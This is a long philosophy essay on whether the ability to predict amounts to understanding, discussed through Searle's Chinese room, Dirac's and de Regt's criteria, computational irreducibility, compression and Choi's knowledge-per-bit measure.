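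A prediction from a strict law isn't always an explanation. Otherwise, a Babylonian with a sufficiently strict rule for eclipses would have explained them. The barometer is the standard example. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, supposes for the sake of argument that a storm always follows a sharp fall in the barometer reading. We can then deduce the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Salmon also mentions mariners who, long before Newton, could predict the tides from the position and phase of the Moon but had no idea why the water rose.

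The direction of a deduction also matters. If we know the Sun's elevation, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the length of its shadow. Both deductions give correct answers, but only the first explains its answer, since the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be as tall as it is.

A supporter of the prediction criterion could reply that the man with the barometer is not such a good predictor, because the gap in his understanding leads him to wrong predictions in cases outside his experience. If he carries the barometer up a hill a hundred metres high, the reading will fall by about 12 millibars, as it might ahead of bad weather. If all he knows is the correlation, he will expect a storm, whereas someone who knows that the instrument measures the pressure of the air above it will not.

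In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Heather Douglas argues more generally for reconnecting prediction and explanation. She accepts that the symmetry thesis failed, but she thinks philosophers overreacted when they stopped discussing the two together. (When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph that traced the importance of explanations to their predictive force.) In her view, explanations are tools for generating new predictions, and we should judge a scientific explanation by how well it does this.

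Prediction is a good test of an explanation that somebody already has, but making the predictions doesn't guarantee that a person has the explanation. An astronomer who can explain eclipses could give the operator a list of forecasts, or rules for producing them, without sharing the explanation.

Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, goes further and proposes that the purpose of understanding is prediction. One objection is that scientists often have to sacrifice one to get the other. Statistical models in ecology may predict well but be very hard to understand, and the idealisations that make a model easier to follow can make its predictions worse, as EQUATION shows. Walters replies that an unintelligible model only takes more time and effort to understand, and that people can't use a model without some idea of why it works and how far to trust it.

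Walters also imagines a room in which a person effortlessly makes correct predictions about everything in the real world, as if an oracle supplied them. She sees no reason to deny that this person understands, and thinks their understanding might even seem complete. She argues that the room seems strange because people expect the world to surprise them, and in this room it never would. But if the oracle sat in the Chinese room and whispered each next character to the operator, he would never get a character wrong and would still know no more about hamburgers than before. Walters could fairly object that her person predicts everything, including what people do after reading the answers, and not just marks on paper. If so, the range of the predictions matters, and perfect accuracy about one sort of thing doesn't make up for knowing nothing about the rest.

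### Knowing how it works and having to run it anyway

Critics of the symmetry thesis also argued that a theory can explain what it can't predict. According to Douglas, Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biology explains without predicting, and Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that it doesn't allow anyone to predict. Computation is a cleaner example because it involves no chance and nothing about the process has to be hidden.

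A programmer can know every step of SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and explain what each step does and why the designers included it. The function turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. To find out what "hallo" will give, she has to run the function like anyone else. The designers intended this, because a hash function with easily predictable outputs would be little use for protecting passwords.

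The same thing can happen with rules that nobody designed to be obscure. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram studied a procedure called Rule 30 in the 1980s. It starts with a single black cell in an endless row of white ones and builds each new row from the one above. To colour a cell, look at the cell directly above it and at that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

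| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

The middle column continues 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and looks so disorderly that Wolfram used it as a source of random numbers. A child can learn the rule in a few minutes, but using it to find the colour of the middle cell in row 1,000,000 means colouring about half a trillion cells. An operator colouring one cell a second would need nearly 16,000 years.

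Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes about as much work as running it. He believed that Rule 30 was irreducible but had no proof, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether the work of finding the *n*th cell in its middle column must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

For programs in general, there is a proof that some predictions are impossible. It goes back to Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Suppose that someone has written a rulebook, PREDICT, for working out whether a program will ever stop. The operator looks up the text of any program and any input, follows the rules, and after a finite number of steps always has the correct answer. One could then write a second rulebook, CONTRARY, for an operator who receives the text of a program:

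1. Use PREDICT to find out whether this program would ever stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, go round in circles for ever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

The operator now receives the text of CONTRARY itself. If PREDICT's answer is that CONTRARY will stop, he never stops. If its answer is that CONTRARY will not stop, he stops. PREDICT is wrong either way, so no such rulebook can exist.

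The proof also has a version with a deadline, which is relevant to the rulebook in the Chinese room even though the rulebook always produces an answer eventually. Suppose a predictor needed only half an hour to find the answer that any program would give to a yes-or-no question within an hour. Someone could write a program that spent the first half-hour using the predictor to predict its own answer, then gave the opposite answer within the hour, making the prediction wrong.

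These results rule out a method that works for *every* program. They don't show that any particular program is hard to predict, and many are easy. They also put little limit on how well someone can understand a program. In 1980 a student could have written a program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and stopped when it found one. She would have understood every line and what the program was looking for, but nobody knew for certain whether it would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Mathematicians learned a great deal about numbers from his proof, but hardly anything about how her program worked.

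This is a problem for the prediction criterion, which has to specify whether running a program counts as predicting its output. If it does, the man in Searle's room can predict every answer in the conversation, so he understands the conversation. If it doesn't, the programmer can't predict her hash function's output for a new word, so she doesn't understand the function. Neither result is acceptable if "understanding" has its usual meaning.

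### Seeing the answer coming

The physicist Paul Dirac's criterion avoids both results. Feynman reports in his *Lectures on Physics* that Dirac said he understood an equation if he could work out the character of its solutions without solving it.

If an object falls through air and the drag grows with the square of its speed *v*, the speed changes at the rate *g* − *kv*², where *k* depends on the object and the air. Solving this exactly takes some calculus, but one can see without it that the object starts from rest with the full acceleration *g*, and that the acceleration falls towards zero as the object speeds up and *kv*² approaches *g*. So the speed levels off towards √(*g*/*k*) and never exceeds it. A feather has a much larger *k* than a cannonball, so it reaches its top speed almost at once, while the cannonball takes much longer.

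Someone who sees this also knows something about EQUATION that isn't in EQUATION itself. Since the formula leaves out drag, it will overestimate how far objects fall, and the error will grow with the length of the fall. She could guess which test questions it gets wrong before seeing the results.

By Dirac's criterion, the programmer largely understands her hash function. She can predict that the output will have 64 characters and that changing one letter of the message will usually scramble them all, though she can't predict the characters themselves. Rule 30 is also partly predictable. In the table above, every row from the second onwards begins with 110, and the next digit is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd ones. The rule guarantees this pattern, because when a row starts with 110, the next row must too, and its fourth cell must be the opposite of the fourth cell above. So we know that the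 fourth cell from the left in row 1,000,000 is white without colouring half a trillion cells. An operator who had filled in rows for years without looking for patterns might not know this.

The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt has turned a similar idea into an account of scientific understanding. In his 2017 book, he calls a theory T intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations", a criterion Walters quotes. For example, someone using the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can tell without calculating that heating a gas in a sealed tin raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

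Unlike Dirac, de Regt explicitly says that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the person using it. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) argue that which theories are intelligible can change over time, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* identifies scientists' own skills as the main factor. One person may see at a glance what follows from a diagram, while another needs the algebra.

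*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) proposes that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave, and that the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. This fits EQUATION, whose world without air is fictional. The proposal also places the understanding in the person who uses the theory, and a table of correct answers gives that person nothing to reason with.

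Christiaan Huygens is an awkward case for de Regt. He followed Newton's theory of gravitation well enough to work out its consequences for the shape of the Earth, yet he found attraction across empty space absurd. If recognising a theory's consequences is enough to make it intelligible, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens, though he would have denied it. It seems right to say that he understood the theory but didn't believe it. In that case, he may have understood what the theory implied without thinking that it helped him understand why planets move as they do.

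On either criterion, an operator who can *only* calculate doesn't understand what he is doing. De Prony's workers could do their additions without knowing whether the next page of logarithms would rise quickly or slowly. The man who turns 3 into 44.1 by rote can't say whether 6 will give twice or four times as much until he has done the calculation. Turing, by contrast, could see that his chess program would be defenceless against forks without working through a game that included one.

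But passing Dirac's test doesn't require knowing the subject matter. A mathematician who is told only that *g* − *kv*² is the rate at which *v* changes will see that *v* levels off at √(*g*/*k*), but she may have no idea whether *v* is the speed of a parachutist or the size of a population. Similarly, the operator in the Chinese room could get to know the rulebook so well that he could predict which questions would lead to long answers and which would send him back to the start of the story. He would then understand the procedure in Dirac's sense without understanding any Chinese. De Regt's criterion requires a little more, because a physicist who uses a theory of gases has to know which of its terms stands for pressure.

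An operator could also nominally meet both criteria by copying answers from a card. Suppose the physicist wrote her rules of thumb on it: if the time doubles, write "four times as far"; if someone asks about a feather, write "much less than the formula gives". The operator would then give the qualitative consequences without any exact calculation, but he would understand no more than when he was multiplying by 9.8. De Regt can answer that the operator only writes the consequences down and doesn't *recognise* them. That is surely true, but it is hard to say what recognising them involves without using the idea of understanding again.

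## Is it circular to define understanding by prediction?

The prediction criterion requires only that S can predict how T will behave on new inputs. Unlike de Regt's criterion, it doesn't refer to *recognising* consequences, and we can explain what a prediction is without mentioning understanding. So the definition isn't circular as it stands, but it could become circular depending on what counts as predicting.

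*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that predictive ability comes closer than rival definitions to the nature of intelligence, while conceding that creativity and learning remain hard to explain this way. Intelligence isn't quite the same as understanding, but anyone who defines either by prediction has to account for the operator, who consistently produces the right outputs.

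### Running a program and predicting it

Take a program, ODDSUM, that adds up the first *n* odd numbers one at a time. Given 4, it adds 1, 3, 5 and 7 and returns 16. An operator can run it by hand. Suppose that this counts as predicting its output:

1. Whoever can predict a program's outputs on new inputs understands the program.
2. Whoever runs a program obtains its output for any input.
3. Obtaining an output by running the program counts as predicting it.
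4. So whoever runs a program understands it.
5. The operator runs the program, and so does the system he belongs to.
6. So both of them understand it.

Of the four combinations, the only one left is that both the operator and the system understand the computation. One might deny that the operator runs the program by himself while the rules are on paper, but not once he has memorised it. The criterion isn't circular, but it has become so easy to meet that every operator meets it.

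The natural response is to reject line 3 and require the predictor to get the output in another way. This is possible for ODDSUM because the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Given 1,000, the program does 999 additions to reach a million, while a predictor needs only one multiplication.

But someone could write "multiply the number by itself" on a card and give it to an operator who has never heard of odd numbers. He would predict ODDSUM perfectly by running a second program, SQUARE. If he doesn't have to understand SQUARE, then he can understand ODDSUM just by running another program that he doesn't understand. If he does have to understand it, the criterion requires him to predict SQUARE without running it. That takes a third computation, and the same question arises about that one.

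The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus described three ways a justification can fail, which *The Regress Problem* lists as the modes of infinite regress, hypothesis and circularity. In an infinite regress, each reason needs another reason, without end. In hypothesis, a reason is simply assumed, and in circularity, the reasons lead back to the claim itself. Definitions can fail in the same ways, and the problem with SQUARE is a regress.

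A regress can be harmless. Every whole number has a successor, for example, and that is no objection to arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* separates cases where the regress itself might be a reason to reject a theory from other cases. This regress looks harmful, since the operator would have to master an endless series of computations before he understood how to add odd numbers. A defender could stop the series by letting some simple abilities count as understanding without any further prediction. That is plausible, since people have to begin with some basic abilities, but the defender would then have to explain why carrying out ODDSUM can't be one of them.

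It is also hard to say what counts as running a program. An operator who did ODDSUM in Roman numerals, or added the odd numbers in pairs, wouldn't follow the program step by step, but he would hardly have found another way to the answer. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the same problem in defining computational irreducibility. A process should still count as irreducible if the only other route to step *n* goes through steps "not too different" from the real ones, but it is hard to say how different is too different. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) offers a formal definition and proves that the *n*th state of an irreducible process cannot be computed faster than by simulating the process. If we forbid the predictor to run an irreducible program, or anything too much like it, nobody can meet the criterion for that program.

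Some of this trouble comes from making the program itself the thing to be predicted. EQUATION calculates how far an object falls, so running it predicts the fall without a second computation, and no regress starts. But an operator who runs EQUATION by hand gets the same figures as the system, so unless something else distinguishes the two, they deserve the same credit for understanding falling objects.

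### An impossible room?

The same issue came up in an online discussion of the robot philosopher who argues that humans can't understand COBOL. One participant quoted Dirac's criterion and suggested testing whether someone who hears all but the last word of a sentence can narrow down the ending further than to the common words that fit the grammar. A Chinese speaker can do this, but the participant thought the Chinese room might not be able to. Another participant proposed what is in effect the prediction criterion.

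A reply pointed out that the room must be able to predict how a sentence will end. People outside can ask in Chinese which words are likely to end a sentence, and the rulebook has to produce the answer a Chinese speaker would give. Yet the commenter added that the room "definitionally" does this without understanding. The commenter therefore thought the Chinese room was logically impossible, and warned that reasoning from its existence could lead to nonsense. Someone conceded that a room that couldn't answer such questions wouldn't be a fully working Chinese room.

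Three claims are in play, and they can't all be true:

- A working Chinese room can predict likely next words.
- Whatever can predict them understands Chinese.
- The room doesn't understand Chinese.

The commenter keeps the second claim and concludes that such a room is impossible. Searle would keep the third and conclude that prediction isn't enough for understanding. Either move is logically permissible. But a critic who supports the second claim only with the prediction criterion assumes what Searle denies, and a defender of Searle who supports the third only by citing the story assumes what the story was meant to prove. Both beg the question, which is Sextus's mode of hypothesis.

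As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the story, its premise is only that Searle himself understands no Chinese, and his claim about computers is a conclusion he draws from it. So the word "definitionally" is a mistake, and without it the contradiction disappears. Someone who accepts the prediction criterion can say that the room is possible and understands Chinese, as defenders of the systems reply do.

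The contradiction returns when the man memorises the rulebook. He then answers the question about likely next words himself, yet by stipulation he doesn't understand. The criterion and the story therefore conflict, and each side needs evidence from outside them. Searle's side can point to Kaernbach's participants, who mastered the rules for their letters without learning what the letters meant, though their task was tiny. The critic can cite Levesque's doubt that anyone could memorise an adequate book for Chinese and stay ignorant of the language. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't assume the conclusion either.

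### Who marks the answers?

We can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by seeing whether it happens on time, but a reply in conversation is harder to check. If someone asks the room whether the man in the story was right to leave without paying, several answers would be sensible and many wouldn't, and it seems to take a person who understands Chinese and restaurants to tell which are which. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi holds that correctness is always relative to a domain. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in arithmetic with only two numbers, and a reply in conversation is correct relative to an evaluator's judgment.

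Defining correctness by a judge's approval could make the definition of understanding circular. The room understands if its answers are correct, and they are correct if a judge who understands approves of them. If the criterion applies to everyone, the judge understands only if the judge's own answers are correct. Gratton (1995), in *Aspects of the Logic of Infinite Regress Arguments*, explains how circular definitions entail infinite regresses. Here, the regress is an endless series of judges, each of whom certifies the one before.

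The definition is circular only if the judge's approval *makes* an answer correct. The story determines the answer to "Did the man eat the hamburger?", even though it takes someone who reads Chinese to check it. Similarly, people had diseases before there were doctors to detect them. For questions of taste or tact, an answer may be correct only because the judge approves of it, and in those cases the definition seems circular.

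A tester can avoid using judges by covering the last word of a printed sentence and checking whether the room produces that word. Marking the answer takes no understanding, because the tester only compares it with the printed word. But an operator could learn to pass this test by habit.

### Who makes the prediction?

The man who turns 3 into 44.1 has never heard of falling objects. Someone else has to read the 3 as seconds and the 44.1 as metres, so perhaps *he* does not predict anything about a fall.

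*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, "bridge principles" connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. The last condition excludes cases in which only an outsider reads a prediction off the model. The bridge principles must also belong to the system, meaning that they are fixed in advance and operate automatically.

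Without a rule like this, almost anything would count as predicting almost anything else. Some philosophers, including Searle, have argued that a waterfall computes anything, even chess moves, if its states are labelled suitably. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that anyone using the waterfall to play chess would need a method for turning positions into states of the water and the water back into moves, and that any such method would almost certainly have to work out the moves by itself. He argues that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve the problem on its own.

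Suppose a clerk at the slot reads a stopwatch, passes in the number and marks off the result on a tape measure. The whole system, including the clerk, predicts how far objects fall, while the operator inside only multiplies. So this repair lets the operator and the system differ. They still differ if the operator memorises the formula, because the clerk still does the measuring. If the operator took over the stopwatch and tape measure too, it would be less odd to say that he knew something about falling objects.

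The Chinese room is a harder case. Freeborn suggests taking the Chinese language as the target, and allows that the agent might be the room and the person together. While the rulebook is only on paper, the model is in the system and not in the operator. But no clerk converts the characters on their way in or out, so a man who memorised the whole rulebook would seem to satisfy all four conditions himself.

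### Harder questions, less memory and less time

One can also make predicting more demanding by requiring new inputs, which excludes a machine that has merely stored some answers. The tester doesn't have to try every input. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, supposes for the sake of argument that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it could reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A machine without that capacity would have at most about one chance in 10²⁷ of replying sensibly in three-quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random.

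If understanding means predicting the output for new inputs, we have to say which inputs. Aaronson's example is the question "Is 432,150 composite?", meaning whether it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. This question belongs both to a family that people find very hard, about large numbers in general, and to one they find very easy, about large numbers ending in 0. A correct answer doesn't show which family the person can handle. Aaronson proposes that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a large family of questions in a reasonable time. He adds that to know the answer to a single question, a person needs a fast method for some family that includes it and must recognise that the question belongs to that family.

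So the definition again relies on recognising. That isn't a problem in this example, because anyone can check for a final 0 by following a simple procedure. In a conversation about restaurants, though, working out what sort of question someone has asked may be most of what there is to understand.

New inputs don't distinguish the operator from the system. The rules are general, so he handles a new question as well as the system does. He would fail only if the tester took away the rule book and he hadn't memorised it.

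Limits on memory rule out Block's table of ready-made replies. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. At five bits per English word, a conversation of about 140 words has roughly 10²⁰⁰ possible versions, as many as a store of that size has bits. Such a conversation lasts less than a minute. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a later calculation that reduces the limit to a few seconds.

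Some critics of Searle argue that a program that converses well while being compact and efficient must contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, as a mind would. Aaronson calls this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. It would mean that a program has a mind *because* the computing resources it needs grow moderately with the length of the conversation, while a giant table with the same answers has no mind. Even if the reply is right, it is about what the rulebook contains, not what the operator knows.

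If the test has a time limit, an operator working with a pencil would be far too slow to pass for a Chinese speaker. The system can't work faster than its operator, so it would fail too, even though an electronic computer running the same program would pass.

A stricter limit would require the predictor to reach the answer before the program does. The operator could then pass the test when the system fails it, but not the reverse. A system that only runs ODDSUM can't finish before ODDSUM does, but an operator who knows about squares can. The operator with the card can too, so the regress returns.

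### Shorter descriptions

Prediction is closely related to compression, because we don't need to store what we can predict. Write L(D) for the number of bits it takes to record some data, L(M) for the length of a model, and L(D | M) for what we still have to record once we have the model. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D).

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give the example of a station that reports every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 bits a day. Suppose, to simplify, that each day rain falls either in a single six-hour block or not at all. The block can start at 19 different hours, so there are 20 possibilities including no rain, and 5 bits are enough to distinguish them. If stating the rule takes 500 bits, the 19 bits saved each day add up to more than that after 27 days.

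Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression, which some computer scientists treat as the same thing, and they give good examples. In the sixteenth century Tycho Brahe compiled a huge catalogue of planetary positions. A stenographer could shorten it by exploiting regularities in the notation, whereas Johannes Kepler shortened it by finding regularities in how the planets move. Compression can even make a subject harder to follow. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single connective, ↑, meaning "not both", but "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), which is harder to reason with.

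Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and makes its data easier to predict and compress. This definition isn't circular, because it doesn't presuppose what understanding is. It also allows an operator and a system to differ in what they understand. A clerk with the right card can expand each 5-bit weather report into 24 letters without knowing that R stands for rain, because the model is on the card.

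If the clerk learns the card by heart, the case is less clear. Queloz and Beckmann accept models that people can't put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position, so they can't dismiss the clerk's model just because he couldn't explain it. They could say the model is in his head without being his. Defenders of the virtual mind reply say much the same about a memorised Chinese program, and both groups would need to explain what makes a model someone's own.

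### A goal instead of a definition

Walters arrives at prediction by considering a different circularity. The philosopher Michael Hannon argues that the point of understanding is to identify good explainers. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, reports a widespread assumption that the goal of explanation is understanding. Walters says that these views together form a loop in which understanding and explanation serve each other.

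The purposes are circular, but this needn't make the definitions viciously circular. Farmers grow hay to feed horses and may keep the horses to bring in the hay, and we can still say what hay is. Walters grants that the two might reinforce each other but objects that this would tell us little about either. She proposes that both serve prediction.

Queloz and Beckmann address the circularity in another way, by defining understanding and explaining independently of each other. On their account, to understand is to have a model, and to explain is to try to pass it on to someone else. We look for good explainers because explaining well is a sign that a person has the model, and people who have it tend to cope when circumstances change.

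Treating prediction as the goal of understanding avoids the difficulties about ODDSUM, because a goal needn't define the activity that aims at it. The goal of eating is nourishment, but a patient on a drip gets nourishment without eating. Similarly, an operator with a card could get correct predictions without understanding anything. So on this view, the operator and the system may differ in whether they understand, but we can't determine from the goal alone when they differ.

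Walters suggests that understanding may consist in managing a body of information, which includes judging how far to trust each piece of it in a given context. An operator who just follows the rulebook makes no such judgments while he works. The rulebook might contain instructions for making them, for instance about which parts of a story to discount when they conflict. But her argument starts from the evolution of human cognition, and a rulebook has no evolutionary history to give it a goal, so extending her view to the room would take a separate argument.

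### Knowing per bit

Choi replaces the question of who understands with a measurement. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs that a system can produce, N, by the length of its complete description in bits, C:

I = log N / C

Two outputs are independent if neither helps to describe the other more briefly. What happens as the problems get bigger matters more than the value of I at any one size. The system memorises if C has to grow with the number of answers, and it *knows* the domain if C stays fixed while the number of answers grows without limit.

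His main example is multiplication. A table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 700. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.6, I is about 0.01. The school method needs the same table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying, which makes 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6*n*. Keeping to 7 bits an entry, as Choi does, we get:

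| Digits in each number | Table: bits | Table: I | Method: bits | Method: I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.0095 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.00019 | 800 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 7 × 10²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 800 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 7 × 10²⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 800 | 0.83 |

For single digits, the table scores slightly higher because the method includes rules that single digits don't need. From two digits on, the method scores higher, and the gap grows with the number of digits. Choi gives 0.00005 for the two-digit table, but his formula yields 0.00019.

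The measure can distinguish between systems that give identical answers. In Choi's terms, a short program for addition knows addition, while a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers without error only computes sums, because it would need more circuitry to handle longer numbers.

Choi argues that in the Chinese room the rulebook must know, because it contains the computation that generalises, and that it makes no difference who runs it. He denies that this is the systems reply, because he doesn't claim that the room as a whole knows anything. Elsewhere he draws the boundary around everything that contributes to the output, which would seem to include the operator, but this changes little. If we add the 10¹⁴ bits that Choi allows for a human brain to the 800 bits of the school method, *I* still grows without limit, although the numbers would need some 150 billion digits before *I* got back to 0.01.

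So the operator and the system can differ in what they understand. Without the book, the operator has no general method for answering in Chinese, but the system does. If he memorises the book, he knows Chinese by Choi's definition, even if he says he doesn't.

Choi avoids the circularity of relying on judges because N counts independent answers, whether or not they are correct, so nobody has to mark the outputs. This means that a system that produced an endless variety of wrong answers would score as well as one that was always right. Choi accepts this and calls such a system a "powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". He still needs an evaluator to say that the room gives *good* answers in Chinese.

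Choi also doesn't offer the measure as a definition of understanding. He reserves "understanding" for constructing and changing the rules, as opposed to having rules that work, and leaves that subject to a later paper. By that standard, Turing understood something about his chess program that the system didn't, since he could see how to improve its rules. But someone could add a chapter of instructions for revising the other chapters, and an operator could follow it as blindly as the rest. That chapter would be part of a fixed program too, so Choi would still have to explain how changing the rules differs from following rules for changing them.

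## What might a person have that a computing system lacks?

An operator and a system can give the same answers and score the same on any test of prediction. To claim that only the operator understands, one has to identify something he has that doesn't show in the answers. The system contains the operator, so whatever he has is also somewhere in the system. But the system as a whole might still lack it, just as a bus can't speak Chinese even if its driver can.

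Philosophers have suggested that a computing system may lack conscious experience, contact with the things its symbols stand for, or the ability to treat marks as symbols. None of these is enough by itself for understanding. In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle is conscious, knows what a hamburger is and follows written rules, but he still knows no Chinese. If the system lacks one of these, that could show it doesn't understand, but something else has to explain the operator's understanding.

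### Causal powers

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he holds that brains are machines and that they think. He allows thought in anything with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", in a passage that *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes with approval. But he denies that a program can supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm can't make anyone wet. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) makes the same point with photosynthesis, which a graphics processor can model perfectly without producing any glucose.

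These examples count against the system only if understanding is like rain or glucose. Understanding might be more like addition, since a simulated adding machine gives real sums. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) mentions that he is typing on a word processor, which simulates a typewriter, and points out that nobody would explain how typewriters work by citing the word-processing program. He is right, but the simulated typewriter did produce a real lecture.

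Searle doesn't say which causal powers matter. Bishop and Nasuto propose metabolism. A living thing constantly makes and repairs its own parts, so it has a stake in what happens to it, and they think this is what makes anything matter to it. As evidence they cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by living rat neurons grown on electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the robot showed no sign of understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that neurons aren't enough without the rest of the organism. But the neurons also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so anyone who thinks understanding depends on organisation would have expected the same result.

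In a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one. Surgeons replace each neuron with a radio-controlled device, which Searle operates from his room by following a program. The rest of Otto's nervous system receives the same signals as before, so he keeps talking normally. If understanding depends on the causal powers of neurons, Otto must lose it at some stage, but he can never report the loss. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar case, in which the patient would keep talking but "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

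Lerchner accepts this kind of result for consciousness, because he thinks replacing living tissue removes what experience is made of. His position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that Otto could lose all understanding of his own words and still say the same things. Whether or not Otto still understands, Searle learns nothing about the conversation from operating the devices. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that only the operator understands, unless Searle happens to know what Otto is talking about.

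### Does understanding need experience?

By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as being about consciousness and *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. The philosopher Terry Horgan defends the change, arguing that genuine intentionality requires inner states with a felt character of their own.

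One reason to agree is that symbols outside a mind seem to get their meaning from people. Müller (2009) points out in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that when a washing machine displays "End", the word means something to him but nothing to the machine. Bishop and Nasuto describe an artist who uses a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights, with one lamp for each square and a colour for each piece. The program would do exactly what it did in a game. So if Turing's paper machine plays chess, that is because of how people use its moves.

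This argument distinguishes the operator from the system only if he knows what the moves mean, as Turing did. An operator who has never heard of chess also depends on the people outside to give his marks meaning.

Understanding may not require experience. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some words before we know what they experience. A French speaker in a dreamless sleep still understands French. Searle could reply that she can consciously understand a French sentence once she wakes up, whereas a pile of paper never can. If so, understanding requires the capacity for experience, but not having an experience at the time.

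The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If all your other answers also fitted the questions people really asked, a teacher would have no reason to say you misunderstood them. It isn't obvious that such a mismatch is possible, but if it is, the experience doesn't determine what you understood.

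Another objection is that if a creature without experience could behave exactly like one that understands, natural selection could not favor either one, so it is unclear why conscious understanding evolved. But it may have evolved because it was the only kind of understanding available to brains. Animals similarly evolved muscular hearts because muscle was what they had, even though a motor can pump blood as well.

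The claim that understanding requires experience is probably more plausible for some subjects than for others. Understanding why a rook is worth more than a knight doesn't seem to require any particular feeling. There is more reason to think that a reader who had never felt hunger would miss something about the man who left the restaurant without eating, but even that reader could explain why the man was likely to look for another restaurant.

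### A dictionary with no way out

Searle's man handles the characters for "hamburger" without knowing that they have anything to do with food. In 1990 Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a character leads only to more characters. He proposed grounding some symbols in the ability to pick out things by sight, touch and other senses, and building other symbols from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

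The *robot reply* to Searle is based on a similar idea. On this view, a computer shut up in a room can't know what words mean, but one in a robot body, with cameras and arms, might learn as a child does.

Searle answers that a camera would only give him more symbols. Its signals would reach him as binary digits on a ticker tape, and he would follow the rulebook to process them. He would have more work but still wouldn't know what a hamburger was. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the idea that thinking is just the manipulation of symbols.

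Searle is probably right about what he himself would learn from the tape, but the claim was about the robot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man in the middle is the wrong sort of causal connection with the world, which doesn't mean that every connection would fail.

Harnad himself doesn't think contact is enough. He later argues that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Lerchner also denies that sensors could make a robot conscious, but he accepts that they solve the reference part of the problem, because they connect the robot's symbols to things outside it.

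If understanding depends on contact with the world, either the operator or the system could be the one that understands. An operator who speaks Chinese and has eaten hamburgers has that contact, and a rulebook with no sensors doesn't. But if engineers connect the room to cameras and a kitchen, and a man who knows no Chinese takes over as operator, the system has the contact instead.

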